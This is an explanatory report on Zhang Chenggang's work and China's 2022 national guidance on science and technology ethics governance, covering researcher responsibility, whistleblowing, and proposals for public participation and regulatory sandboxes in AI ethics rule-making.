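# Zhang Chenggang on science and technology ethics governance in China

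## Who Zhang Chenggang is and what the 2022 national guidance says

Zhang Chenggang (张成岗) is a Chinese sociologist who studies technology, risk and the ethics of emerging technologies. He has taught at Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2002. According to his university profile, Tsinghua University's *Zhang Chenggang*, he is a professor in the sociology department and directs the Center for Social Innovation and Risk Management in the School of Social Sciences. The department's Chinese staff list, 清华大学's *师资名单*, also lists disaster research and science and technology policy among his fields. An undated commercial directory, Asia Growth Partners' *Chenggang Zhang*, credits him with a doctorate from Nanjing University, visiting posts in Paris and Illinois, and a Chinese translation of Zygmunt Bauman's *Postmodern Ethics*. The directory gives the same e-mail address as the Tsinghua profile,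 so it presumably describes the same man, but it is the only source for those details. Several other researchers share his romanised name, and some share the characters too, so a byline without the Tsinghua affiliation does not reliably identify him.

Zhang wrote in 2019 about how scientists, engineers and the public should divide responsibility for technology. In 2024, Zhang and a co-author, Pan, wrote about making ethical rules for AI together with the people those rules affect. In March 2022, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued a document on similar questions, the Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics (hereafter the 2022 Opinions). Xinhua's *Sci-tech ethics guideline to effectively prevent risks* (2022) called it the country's first national guideline on the subject.

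A handful of Chinese and English web and news searches turned up no comment by Zhang on the 2022 Opinions. That is weak evidence that he never made one, but it does mean that nobody should take the official text as a statement of his views. Others in his field were quick to respond. The journal *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* described a surge of academic meetings, the first of them eleven days after publication, in an editors' note printed ahead of Wang Tianmin 王天民 and Gao Jianzhu 高涧竹 (2022), in *科技异化新态势下伦理治理的新精神*. Zhang's department colleague Li Zhengfeng, whose listed fields include the governance of science and technology ethics, discussed the subject in an interview, China News Service's *Without ethics, will technology backfire on humanity?*

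### What the term covers

The 2022 Opinions open by defining "science and technology ethics" (科技伦理) as the values and rules of conduct that people must follow in scientific research, technology development and related activities. This report uses the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025).

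The definition is wider than research ethics in the usual sense, which deals with honest data and the protection of people and animals in experiments. In *论科技伦理的治理创新*, an article on innovation in ethics governance, Ji Haiqing 计海庆 (2022) sees two shifts in the document. The first is from reacting to bad consequences towards managing a technology from its origin through to its use. The second is from the professional morals of researchers and engineers towards the ethical problems of the products themselves, where Ji thinks most problems now arise.

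Wang Shuo 王硕, who works in the same Tsinghua school as Zhang, argues in *科技伦理研究的身份困境分析* that the concept has grown blurrier as it has become fashionable. In Wang's account, the term now extends beyond both research ethics and the ethics of technology, towards something like the social ethics of a technological age. This breadth matters for the policy because an institution can check whether a volunteer signed a consent form far more easily than whether a product suits society.

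### How it became a national matter

Genetics and embryo research put science and technology ethics on China's national agenda. Joy Zhang (no connection to Zhang Chenggang's work), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel trace the history in *Chinese Academics Are Becoming a Force for Good Governance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In 2003 a Shanghai scientist, Hui Zhen Sheng, created human-rabbit embryos. She had approval, but the authorities banned such research soon after critics abroad objected. In 2015 Junjiu Huang used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on nonviable human embryos, and the ministries asked bioethicists how to respond. Some wanted to denounce Huang. Others, led by Xiaomei Zhai, pointed out that the experiment had broken no Chinese or international rule, and the ministries accepted their advice.

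In November 2018, He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. Within a day, 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning the experiment. Prosecutors charged He with illegal medical practice, which some Chinese observers considered an embarrassing stretch of the law because medical evidence of severe harm was lacking when he was sentenced. China evidently lacked a clear legal basis for acting on breaches of ethical norms, even norms that nearly all its scientists shared. Chinese academics pressed for rules on genome and embryo research in the Civil Code and the criminal law. When the government circulated a 32-page draft regulation on genetic research, scholars from 16 institutions sent back 40 pages of revisions, and the government adopted some of them.

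In July 2019 the Party's Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform, which Xi Jinping chairs, approved a plan to create a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission. The Civil Code that took effect in January 2021 included a clause on medical research involving human genes and embryos, as Wang Xiaoli 王小理 noted in *试论我国生物科技伦理治理现代化的问题和策略*, a survey of biotechnology ethics. The Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft of the guidance for comment in July 2021, and the reform commission adopted a version that December.

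AI had reached the agenda separately. Xi had called in 2018 for its "healthy development" with the help of laws and ethics, according to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China. The 2022 Opinions mention neither He Jiankui nor any other scandal. The reasons they give are that ethical challenges are multiplying while institutions remain incomplete and some fields lag behind others.

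### Requirements and principles

The document sets five requirements for governance. One of them, "ethics first", aims at prevention by applying ethical demands from the start of a project and throughout it. Liu Junrong, a medical ethicist in Guangzhou, told Zhang Fan 张帆 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that putting this into practice is still a problem, and that it depends on researchers following the approved plan as well as on the committee that approves it.

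The second requirement is to govern according to law and to speed up legislation. The third is agile governance (敏捷治理), which means watching for ethical risks early, tracking them, and adjusting both the methods of governance and the ethical norms as a technology changes. Government departments are to push universities, companies and other bodies to follow emerging technologies and propose countermeasures. The guidance also calls for a fast review procedure for emergencies such as epidemics. It sets no timetable for revising a norm and specifies no event that would trigger a revision. Agile governance is also in slight tension with the second requirement, because officials are supposed to turn important norms into laws promptly, and a law is usually harder to adjust than a guideline.

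The remaining two requirements are to fit the system to China's stage of development, society and culture, and to cooperate internationally. Under the last requirement, joint research across borders must pass ethics review in each partner's country, and if the ethical risk is high, Chinese authorities must have experts check the review results.

Five ethical principles follow:

- Research should advance human wellbeing, which includes economic development, livelihoods and the environment.
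- Researchers must respect the right to life. They should avoid physical and psychological harm as far as possible, protect dignity and privacy, and let participants know what is involved and choose. With laboratory animals they should reduce, replace and optimise.
- Fairness and justice require respect for religious and cultural differences, and no discrimination between social groups.
- Those who run projects should assess risks objectively, handle uncertainty prudently, and prevent misuse that could endanger society, public safety or ecosystems.
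- Openness and transparency cover accurate public information, the disclosure of ethically sensitive work, and "reasonable participation" by stakeholders and the public.

Xiangli Bin, then a vice-minister of science and technology, told Xinhua that experts in science, ethics and law had developed these principles after long study, drawing on international consensus and suggestions from many scientists. He described experts consulting other experts, although the ministry also opened the draft to comment.

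The text doesn't rank the principles or explain what to do when they conflict, for example, when a medical AI system would help many patients but needs more of their data than privacy would normally allow. Jiang Xiaojuan, a governance scholar at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a related complaint in November 2026, saying that the field has enough consensus but too little action, partly because its principles lack concrete standards of measurement (Liu Yin 刘垠, 2026, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*).

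### Who has to do what

The national commission created after 2019 guides and coordinates the system and draws up the list of research activities with high ethical risk. The Ministry of Science and Technology runs its secretariat, and the commission's member agencies write norms, oversee reviews and handle education in their own fields. Local governments and industry regulators supervise the institutions under them, investigate major cases, and arrange expert re-review, in which outside experts reassess high-risk projects that an institution's own committee has already passed.

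Under the guidance, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies have the "main responsibility" for managing ethics day to day. Each is to set up an ethics review committee where its circumstances call for one, give it the means to work independently, and investigate violations by its own staff. If the institution itself or its head is suspected, the authority above it investigates. This arrangement places review close to the work, among people who understand it, but the committee judging a project usually belongs to the employer that wants the project done. The guidance calls for independence but has no rule on who appoints the members or how many must come from outside.

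Individual researchers must learn the rules, stay within the scope the committee approved, take care when publishing sensitive results, and report violations. Learned societies are to promote self-discipline and public understanding. The document also called for a new society, the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics. More than four and a half years later, on 27 November 2026, it held its founding meeting at Fudan University in Shanghai (Wen Jinghua 温竞华 and Fan Xianglong 樊相龙, *新华鲜报丨推动科技向上向善 中国科技伦理学会成立*, 2026).

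The 2022 guidance mentions AI in three places, each time alongside the life sciences and medicine. It requires institutions working in these fields to set up an ethics review committee, whatever their circumstances. It directs the authorities to write norms and guidelines for these fields, and calls for legislative research to concentrate on them between 2021 and 2025. None of its principles is specific to AI, and the word "algorithm" does not appear.

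The 2022 Opinions explicitly require committee approval only for research that involves humans or laboratory animals. Everything else needs "an ethical risk assessment or review", which could be less demanding than committee approval. A company training a model without human subjects would need to have a committee, but the Opinions alone would not clearly oblige it to get that committee's approval.

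### What force it has

The 2022 Opinions are a policy document, not a law. They came with a notice ordering all regions and departments to carry them out in light of local conditions, so they are first an instruction to officials. They affect laboratories and companies mostly through the regulations, funding conditions and internal rules that those officials then write.

CSET's translator points out that the title changed from "Guiding Opinions" in the draft to "Opinions" in the final version, which is a lower grade of Chinese policy document. Ji, however, lists a higher level of governance among the document's effects. Both can be right, since the translator is describing the label and Ji is describing where authority lies. The issuers probably matter more in practice, because a ministry has little power to direct other ministries of equal rank, whereas the two general offices speak for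 the Party centre and the cabinet.

The draft, available in English as CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), closely resembles the final text, but the changes did not all go in the same direction.

| Subject | Draft, July 2021 | Final text, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Governing by law | Not among the basic requirements | One of five requirements |
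| Compulsory committee approval | Research with high ethical risk to humans or laboratory animals | All research involving humans or laboratory animals |
| Public participation | Projects must set up mechanisms for it | Projects must encourage it |
| Outside scrutiny | Officials explore a public register of committees and risky projects, with "supervision by society" | High-risk activities must register; "supervision by society" is gone |
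| National commission | The highest advisory, review and regulatory body | A body that guides, coordinates and promotes |
| Longest ban for violators | Permanent exclusion from relevant research | Exclusion from government-funded work for a set period |

Review inside institutions became stricter while the public's role shrank. The drafters gave no reasons, so calling this a deliberate trade-off would be a guess.

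The penalties in the final text are mostly professional and financial. Authorities can order a researcher to correct or stop a project, take back funding, withdraw honours, cancel professional certifications, and bar the person from publicly funded work. Officials and Party members also face discipline, and suspected crimes go to the courts under existing law. Scientists who depend on state grants have more to lose than those with private money, and He Jiankui returned to research and business after leaving prison in 2022.

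The 2022 Opinions name companies among the institutions that bear the main responsibility. But when the government updated its ethical review measures in February 2023, it ignored bioethicists and lawyers who had urged it to extend oversight to industry and other privately funded research, according to the Issues in Science and Technology essay. That September, ten Chinese bodies jointly issued trial measures that set out a general procedure for ethics review (the 2023 Review Measures).

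## What scientists, engineers and the public are responsible for

The 2022 Opinions place the main responsibility for ethics on institutions, while Zhang's earlier article on the social governance of AI, 人工智能的社会治理 (*Forum on Science and Technology in China*, 2019, no. 9), focuses on the public. In the subtitle of this four-page article, he proposes a theoretical path for the public to move from "being made responsible" (被负责任) to "being responsible" (负责任).

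### What "being made responsible" means

The two Chinese phrases differ by one character, 被, which normally marks the passive. Since about 2009, Chinese speakers have also used it sarcastically to complain that someone has imposed or invented a person's status. Jobless graduates whose universities reported them as working were 被就业, "employed" only on paper. If Zhang's phrase works the same way, people are "made responsible" when others assign them duties, or blame them for a technology's effects, without the information or influence they would need to act.

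The phrase could also mean that others carry the responsibility on the public's behalf, as a surgeon does for a patient under anaesthetic. In both readings the public is passive, whereas Zhang wants it to take an active role.

Chinese official texts contain something close to each situation. In June 2019, three months before Zhang's article, the national expert committee on AI governance, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2019), issued principles for AI. One of them, "shared responsibility", calls for an accountability mechanism that sets out the responsibilities of developers, users and 受用者, roughly the people on the receiving end. It also requires that people be told about possible risks and effects. It does not explain what the people on the receiving end are responsible for.

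The 2022 Opinions describe a relationship between scientists and the public that is closer to that of surgeon and patient. They encourage public participation, but most of what they say about the public concerns education. Where "differences in public perception" may cause ethical problems, institutions and researchers are to popularise the science and "guide the public to view such matters scientifically", in CSET's translation. This is reasonable advice when people have misunderstood a technology, but it is less useful when they understand it and still object, as parents might to emotion-reading cameras in classrooms.

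Zhang's contrast also has consequences for experts and firms. If citizens are to answer for how they use AI, experts have to explain it in terms that citizens can act on. Firms have to disclose enough about a system, and leave enough of it adjustable, for a user's choice to make a difference. Citizens would then have to learn about the systems they use, report problems and take part in decisions. The subtitle does not divide the work this way, but it is hard to see how the public could move from one condition to the other without a similar division.

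### Why AI raises the question

Some of Zhang's other writing suggests why he took up responsibility in connection with AI. Zhang Zhengqing 张正清 and Zhang Chenggang (2018), in *第四次革命*, drew lessons for AI from the information ethics of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, and concluded that AI practice should put responsibility first. They saw a new problem of autonomy in what Floridi calls third-order technology. An axe stands between a person and a tree, but in a third-order system technologies act on other technologies with no person in between, as when one program trades shares with another. It is then no use asking who was operating the system, so people need to decide before it runs who will be responsible for it.

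In *技术风险的现代性反思*, an article on risk and modernity, Zhang (2007) had already argued that technological risk is normal, because the parts of technological systems are so tightly coupled and interact in such complex ways that some risk is inevitable. He also warned against a cycle of relying on more technology to solve the problems of technology. In *灾害情境下的风险治理*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, Zhang (2020) added that actions meant to control a risk could lead to a wider one. He argued that local avoidance no longer works against global risks and called for a better mechanism for coordinating the many parties involved.

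If Zhang is right that risk is inevitable, it is reasonable to demand that engineers look for harm, disclose it and respond to it, but not that they prevent all of it. These articles, though, emphasize systems and social arrangements more than the individual engineer's conscience.

### Cao Nanyan on knowledge and power

Cao Nanyan 曹南燕 (2000) of Tsinghua argued in *科学家和工程师的伦理责任* that individual scientists and engineers have special ethical duties beyond those of a good citizen, because responsibility depends on knowledge and power. Doctors, lawyers, engineers and rulers can affect others more than most people can, so they have greater responsibilities. Cao took three conditions for responsibility from the philosopher Hans Jonas: a person's actions affect the world, the person controls those actions, and the person can to some extent foresee the results.

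Cao opposed the view that science is neutral and that scientists need only do it well. Cao granted that this belief had been useful in the seventeenth century, when the scientists of the Royal Society promised to keep out of theology and politics in exchange for publishing without censorship. But Cao thought the ideal of pure, detached science had lost its basis, because governments now pay for research to get results and most scientists belong to or work for an organisation. Cao proposed adding to the sociologist Robert Merton's list of scientific norms a duty to think about, predict and assess the possible social consequences of new knowledge.

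This duty comes in degrees. Cao thought it hard to hold the discoverer of a basic principle responsible for applications that nobody could easily predict. But scientists who try to put a theory to use bear some responsibility for the outcome, though not all of it, if they act freely and are an indispensable link in the chain of causes.

Cao called engineers' actual responsibility very limited because managers or politicians control most engineering work. The effects of a bridge or a car are plain to see, which might otherwise suggest that engineers bear even more responsibility. An engineer may have a great deal of knowledge but hardly any power, and the formula does not specify how much responsibility would result.

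### What the 2022 Opinions ask of researchers

The 2022 Opinions turn some of these duties into instructions. Researchers must report conduct that violates ethical requirements and "resolutely resist" it. Project leaders must keep within the approved scope and manage the ethics of their team members and of the whole research process. Institutions must look for ethical risks in their own work and resolve them promptly. For high-risk activities, they must also track the risks as they change and handle ethical emergencies.

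Cao derives a person's duties from what that person knows and can do, whereas the Opinions mostly derive them from the person's post. Wang Qinge 王秦歌, in *从分野到会通*, describes a similar divide in research on the values of engineering and traces it to language. Research that starts from the English word "engineering" focuses on engineers, their designs and their professional ethics, while research that starts from the Chinese 工程 (*gongcheng*), which also means a project, focuses on whole projects and collective ethics. Cao wrote in Chinese but drew heavily on Western debates about the individual engineer. The Opinions, with their chain of researcher, project leader and institution, are closer to the collective approach.

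Researchers' duty to report is also narrower than Cao's duty to assess consequences. It applies to conduct that violates ethical requirements, while Cao would have scientists consider effects that no rule yet covers.

### An engineer and a recommendation model

Suppose an engineer at a short-video company is checking why a new recommendation model keeps people watching longer. She finds that for a small group of users, mostly teenagers, the model has learned to follow one dieting video with a more extreme one. Nobody designed it to do this, and the company's overall figures look excellent.

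According to Cao, the engineer has to act because she is the one who knows that her work contributes to the harm, and she can foresee it from now on. She should work out how serious it is and tell the people who can change the model. If the company's interests conflict with the users', she should say so openly, and she may have to leave the project if her conscience requires it. Going to the press is a harder decision. Cao noted that a whistleblower's judgement may be mistaken or lack the support of other specialists, and thought each case needs its own analysis. The engineer would be wise to have a colleague check the data first.

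Under the 2022 Opinions, most of the work falls to the company, which must identify and resolve the risk. The project leader must manage it within the team. The Opinions forbid science and technology activities that harm people's physical or mental health, so continuing after the engineer finds the pattern could be a violation, which she would have to report and resist. Her position is less clear when she first finds it, because an unforeseen side effect is not obviously misconduct. Separate Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require providers to assess their models regularly and forbid models that induce addiction.

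Zhang's contrast between being "made responsible" and being responsible in fact also applies to the users. If the company added a notice advising people to watch in moderation, and later pointed out that the teenagers chose every video themselves, the teenagers would have been "made responsible" in the sarcastic sense. To be responsible in fact, they and their parents would need to know what the model is designed to maximise, be able to reset it, and have a way to report what they see that obliges the company to respond. It would then be fair to give them some duties, such as using the controls and reporting the pattern when it comes back. The engineer and the company would still have to act first, because the users cannot see the pattern across thousands of accounts.

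### When the employee lacks power

The engineer may be unable to do much, because she doesn't decide what the company releases and her manager's bonus may depend on viewing time. Jonas's conditions for responsibility include control, so one could argue that she isn't responsible for a model that other people insist on running. Cao recorded that employers often dismiss or transfer employees who speak out anyway, or treat them as troublemakers.

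The best reply is that, although she cannot withdraw the model, she can document the pattern, explain it to those in charge and refuse to describe the model as safe. Knowledge creates some duties even for people with little power, so she is responsible for doing these things, while whoever controls the release is responsible for the release. Cao supports this division, concluding that scientists and engineers still have a duty to predict and assess the effects of technology and to educate the public about science, even though others control their work.

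This reply works only if an employee can speak up safely. Under the 2022 Opinions, researchers must report violations, but the document names no channel for reports and offers no protection from retaliation. Much like the public in Zhang's account, an employee who must report at her own risk has a duty but lacks the means to carry it out.

Professional bodies could take on part of the risk of whistleblowing. Cao observed that some associations support whistleblowers, and that engineers' codes of ethics put public safety first. In *以科学共同体实践机制推进科技伦理治理*, Pan Jianhong 潘建红 and Yang Shanshan 杨珊珊 (2023) argue that the scientific community has an irreplaceable responsibility in ethics governance and should exercise it partly through supervision and evaluation. A society of engineers could check a whistleblower's evidence and publish a warning under its own name. It could not easily stop her employer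 from dismissing her, so she would still need legal protection.

### When everyone shares the responsibility

Zhang wants more people to be responsible, but the more people share a duty, the easier it is for each of them to leave it to the others. When many people contribute to a decision, it is also hard to identify who is morally responsible for it, a difficulty that the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. Zhang knew of this problem, because Bauman's *Postmodern Ethics*, which he cited in 2007, describes undertakings divided among so many people that nobody can be called the author of the result.

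Chinese scholars have written about the same difficulty. *风险社会与"重责政府"困境*, an article in Beihang University's social science journal, uses the term "organised irresponsibility" for cases where a fine division of labour produces a risk and nobody can establish afterwards who was responsible. The government then tends to get the blame. The article proposes that the state, the market and civil society govern together, which by itself would involve even more parties. More recently, Wang Zongjian 王宗鉴 and Wang Jian 王健 (2026) discussed the missing responsibility of "engineering bystanders" in *工程生态中"工程旁观者"的责任缺位及其解决进路*.

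AI gives people more ways to shift blame. Mei Lirun 梅立润 (2023), in *人工智能企业的权力生产及其政治影响*, argues that AI companies gain power from their data and algorithms, and from governments' reliance on them. The companies can then avoid responsibility for how they use that power, because the algorithms are opaque and blame can be passed from one party to another. With the dieting videos, the company might blame the model, the model's developers might blame the training data, and everyone might blame the users for what they clicked on.

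But people can share responsibility without all having the same duty. In *智能社会实验*, a study of social experiments with AI, Yu Ding 俞鼎 and Li Zhengfeng (2024) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability and public accountability. Even if nobody is culpable for what the model first learned, the project leader can still owe an explanation of how it happened, and the company can still owe the public an account of what it did next.

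The 2019 principles call for this kind of differentiation through a mechanism that makes each party's responsibilities clear. For the dieting videos, such a mechanism might give the engineer a deadline for reporting the pattern and the project leader the authority to pause the model. The company would answer for the outcome if either failed to act, and it would have to reply to users' complaints. Neither the 2019 principles nor the 2022 Opinions go into that much detail, and the worry about many hands is fair until a company or a regulator does.

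## Zhang's proposal for making ethical rules for AI with public participation

In a 2019 article, Zhang asked the public to take responsibility for AI. Zhang and Pan Lu 潘璐, of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, later proposed in *参与式伦理规约* (Zhang and Pan, 2024) that the public should also help make the rules. The eleven-page article appeared in a themed section of the Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences (2024) on the ethical risks of frontier science and technology.

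The Chinese title means "participatory ethical norms". The word 规约 can mean a rule or an agreement. The published English title translates it as "regulations", but the abstract uses "norms", which is the better translation because many ethical rules have no legal force.

China already had ethical norms for AI, *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), which the national expert committee on AI governance issued after studying the subject, drafting a text and asking for opinions. Those norms encourage people to join discussions of AI ethics, but only to improve their ethical literacy. Zhang and Pan want the groups that AI affects to help shape the rules.

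### The risks they see

Zhang and Pan divide the ethical risks of AI into technological, cultural, economic and social risks. They also argue more broadly that AI is changing people's ethical ideas, the way society is governed and the relationship between people and technology. If they are right, rules experts write today may rest on assumptions that AI will soon undermine.

Their reading ranges from the data security of generative AI and the ownership of personal data to Francis Fukuyama's *Our Posthuman Future* and Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. Other Chinese researchers describe some of the same risks in more detail. On the technological side, Teng Yan 滕妍, Wang Guoyu 王国豫 and Wang Yingchun 王迎春 (2022), in *通用模型的伦理与治理*, find that general-purpose models can be unreliable, biased and toxic, and can threaten privacy. They also see what could be called a cultural change, as people increasingly relate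 to the world through models built from data. Ding Yihao 丁义浩 (2026), in *协同推进全球人工智能伦理治理*, is more concerned with economic and social risks. Computing power, data and skilled people are becoming concentrated in a few rich countries and large firms, and many older, disabled and poorer people lack the access or skills to benefit from AI.

One product can carry all four kinds of risk. Suppose a school district wants to install cameras that estimate whether pupils are paying attention. The supplier's engineers can measure how often the system misreads a face. Teachers may suspect that the scores will end up in their appraisals, and parents may object to a school that trains children to look attentive. A head teacher might rather spend the money on another member of staff. Only the pupils can report what it is like to be watched all day. No single group knows all of this, which is probably the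 best practical reason for involving several.

### What makes a norm participatory

Zhang and Pan describe participatory norms as involving many parties and a process that is interactive and open. Interaction presumably means that the parties respond to one another rather than each just sending comments to an official. Openness could mean that new groups may join or that the rules can change. It must include at least the latter, because Zhang and Pan recommend an assessment system that adjusts over time.

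Their references include two theories of participation with rather different purposes. Jürgen Habermas argued in *Between Facts and Norms* that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. This test depends on reasons rather than the number of votes, so if 60% of parents vote for the cameras, that doesn't show that the pupils could accept them. Habermas therefore gives participation a moral purpose as well as a practical one, because people are owed a justification for the rules they live under. The standard is very demanding, though, because it assumes that everyone can speak freely and on equal terms.

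Archon Fung's 2006 article on varieties of participation is closer to a checklist for designing public participation. It compares forms of participation by who takes part, how they communicate and reach decisions, and how much influence they have. The participants might be invited interest groups, people chosen by lot or anyone who turns up. They might only listen or they might deliberate. Their influence can range from almost none, through advice, to direct authority over the decision.

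"Many parties" answers Fung's question about who takes part, and "interactive" answers the one about communication. None of the three features determines how much authority the participants have. A school district could hold lively, open meetings with every group and still buy the cameras over their objections.

Zhang and Pan also cite a case in which participation conflicted with ethics review. Ruth Malone and colleagues worked with residents of a poor neighbourhood in San Francisco on a plan to study how local shops sold cigarettes, but the university's review board refused to approve it. Malone and colleagues concluded that academic ethics culture sometimes protects institutional power at the expense of communities. The case matters for any system that relies on committees inside institutions, as China's does, because a committee can follow its principles carefully and still block something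 the affected people want.

### Principles, boundaries and paths

The framework consists of principles, boundaries and paths, and its aim is for AI to develop in a sustained, fair and transparent way. In the ordinary sense, a principle is what the rules should protect, a boundary is what nobody may do, and a path is the procedure for reaching the goal. For the cameras, the principle might be that pupils' dignity comes before convenience, and a boundary might be a ban on putting attention scores in a pupil's permanent record. The path would specify who meets, at what stage, and who has to respond to them. Keeping these apart is useful because people who agree on the principle may still disagree about the boundary.

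Zhang and Pan claim that participatory norms would make governance more efficient, fairer and centered on people. They also say that the parties would have more balanced rights and share responsibility, and that ethical norms would advance together with innovation.

The claim about fairness is plausible, since rules tend to disadvantage groups that had no part in writing them. The claim about efficiency is harder to believe, at least at first, because consulting more people takes longer. Any saving would have to come later, from fewer disputes and fewer product withdrawals.

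Shared responsibility could also leave the public worse off. In *发展人工智能的公众伦理责任研究*, Chen Shiwei 陈仕伟 (2024) lists duties the public owes to the development of AI. People should follow the operating instructions, protect AI and contribute data, though Chen also includes seeking compensation. If the public had these duties but no say in the rules, it would be "made responsible" in the sense Zhang objected to in 2019. Zhang and Pan avoid this in principle by pairing shared responsibility with a balance of rights.

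### What the recommendations would change

Zhang and Pan recommend legislation, an adjustable system for assessing AI ethics, more education and training, active international cooperation, and sandbox trials of regulations. The adjustable assessment and the sandbox are the more distinctive proposals. Three years earlier, in the same journal, Zhang Zhaoxiang 张兆翔, Zhang Jiyu 张吉豫 and Tan Tieniu 谭铁牛 (2021) had called for educational reform, legal regulation and international cooperation in *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*.

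Legislation would give some norms the force they now lack. Shen Kui 沈岿 (2024), a law professor at Peking University, finds in *论软法的实施机制* that AI ethics norms have an "effectiveness deficit". They are vague, scattered and voluntary, and firms have little reason to follow them. Shen offers some support for participation, since he thinks non-binding rules are more persuasive when their makers have consulted and communicated well. But he distinguishes whether a rule should be obeyed from whether people obey it, and to get people to obey he looks to things like compliance pressure, incentives and links with binding law.

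A law could set the content of a norm, such as a ban on storing attention scores, or a procedure, such as a right for pupils and parents to be heard before a school buys the system. Setting the procedure seems to fit Zhang and Pan's proposal better, because the content could then change without a new statute.

An adjustable assessment system would allow reassessment after approval. The school district might first assess the cameras for accuracy and data security. If pupils reported after a term that they had stopped looking out of the window for fear of a low score, the assessors could add a criterion for stress and reassess the cameras. Unlike agile governance in the 2022 Opinions, a workable version would need a trigger for reassessment, such as a fixed date, a major software update or a certain number of complaints. If only the supplier or an official could start a reassessment, the process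 would hardly be participatory.

Education and training would help people without technical backgrounds take part. Wang Shuo sees unequal knowledge and opaque technology as a problem for any ethics based on a social contract, because they make it hard to guarantee a fair bargain. Training would narrow the knowledge gap but not close it, since an evening course would not enable a parent to audit a vision model. Paying for an independent adviser to the parents might do more.

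International cooperation matters because a system built in one country can affect people in another, who cannot take part in the first country's consultations. Ding wants countries to cooperate mainly through the United Nations and to recognise one another's risk categories and assessment procedures without adopting identical rules. That would help regulators, but governments speak for their populations at the UN, so the pupils and parents would be further from the discussion than before.

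### Trying out rules in a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a limited, supervised trial. Britain's financial regulator opened an early one in 2016 so that firms could test new products on real customers. Regulators usually use sandboxes to find out whether a product is safe enough to sell, but Zhang and Pan recommend using them to pilot regulations. For example, one school might let parents opt out of the cameras, while another deletes individual scores at the end of each day. After a term, the district could compare complaints, costs and effects on pupils before choosing a rule for everyone.

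Countries still have little experience with AI sandboxes. Lü Yue 吕悦, Chen Xu 陈旭 and colleagues (2026) compare nine countries in *静态到敏捷* and describe the design of AI sandboxes as exploratory, with countries differing over legal authority and what the sandbox may cover. Luo and Hong, in *Construction of Regulatory Sandbox for Generative AI*, observe that Chinese research has concentrated on financial technology. Zhang Guangwei 张广伟 (2024) had already examined the European Union's AI sandboxes in *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示*, so Luo and Hong are mistaken in adding that nobody in China has studied sandboxes for AI.

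A trial that suspends an existing rule needs someone with the legal power to suspend it. ANZSOG's *Designing regulatory sandboxes* (2025) describes a framework that includes enabling legislation among the things to consider before deciding whether a sandbox is appropriate. So the recommendation on sandboxes probably depends on the one on legislation.

Liability is a more awkward problem. Zhang Guangwei criticises the European scheme for giving participating firms no grounds for reduced liability when they cause harm. Xu Lei 徐磊 (2026), in *实验主义治理*, wants an experimental system for AI to include exemptions from liability as well as protection of rights. Such exemptions will make firms more willing to join, but the pupils did not volunteer to bear the harm an experiment might cause. The organisers of a participatory sandbox would at least have to ask them, and a compensation fund would be a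 reasonable condition.

Small trials can also miss what happens outside them. *基于技术社会实验的自动驾驶伦理风险生成与治理*, an article on self-driving cars in Beihang University's social science journal, argues that existing sandboxes cope poorly with real conditions. It proposes moving governance from test environments into society, using public acceptance as one measure and including affected groups as participants. Zhang and Pan could adopt most of this, but a one-term trial in two schools still would not show whether universities will one day ask applicants for their attention scores.

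### Who takes part, and what happens when they disagree

Whoever chooses the participants has a good deal of influence over the result. Zhang's demand that many parties take part rules out a panel made up only of experts, but a panel of experts and a few citizens who are unlikely to object would still meet it. Even including those citizens would be a change from the draft AI ethics rules that Xinmin Evening News described in *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025), which would fill ethics committees with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

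In *科技伦理治理中的公众参与*, Wang Jichao 王继超 and Zhai Xiaomei 翟晓梅 (2025) see the idea of public participation becoming broader and more representative, and also deeper and more varied. In practice, breadth and depth compete. For example, a district may have to choose between surveying ten thousand parents and holding a serious discussion with forty.

Drawing lots is the obvious way to prevent the smaller group from being hand-picked, but it needs some adjustment. Zhang Xueyi 张学义 and Zhou Zhou 周洲 (2025) measured how sensitive members of the Chinese public were to different values in AI. They found significant differences by age and education, but not by gender or profession. A panel of young graduates would therefore represent the public poorly, even if it had equal numbers of men and women. Reserving places for the people most exposed to a system would also make sense, since a random sample of adults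 in the district would include no pupils.

Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but it will not remove a conflict of interest. The supplier wants to keep the recordings to improve its product, and many parents want them deleted. The framework's boundaries could make certain protections non-negotiable and leave the parties to negotiate the rest. But somebody would still have to set those boundaries, and the parties could have the same disagreement over where to set them. Without a rule for settling it, such as a vote, a veto for those most affected or a reasoned decision by an official, the party that already controls the project will tend to get its way.

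Jiang Xiaojuan (2025) proposes a rival approach in *分布式AI治理*, arguing that regulators understand particular settings far less well than the people and organisations in them, and that central rules take too long to make. Jiang would encourage groups with similar aims to form communities that follow common rules, with technical tools to support mutual trust. The state would deal with serious harm. This reduces disagreement by letting those who disagree form their own groups, which may work well for companies. The argument for including everyone affected is stronger in cases such as a school's camera system, which pupils can't leave so easily.

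### Whether participation can change a decision

The 2022 Opinions call for many groups to govern together, but under the centralised leadership of the Party. The Chinese Academy of Sciences followed the same pattern in its 2022 trial measures for carrying out the Opinions, which placed its ethics work under the leadership of its Party group. Ding, writing in the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, calls the government the designer of ethics governance. The public would therefore take part in making the rules without setting the limits of the process.

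Public participation can still have some influence within those limits. Chinese scholars sent back revisions to the draft regulation on genetic research and got part of what they wanted. In 2023 the authorities published draft rules on generative AI that required providers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After a month of public comment, the final version required only that providers take effective measures to improve it. In 2005 the township of Zeguo in Zhejiang province chose residents by lot to discuss which public works to fund, and the local government funded the projects they ranked highest.

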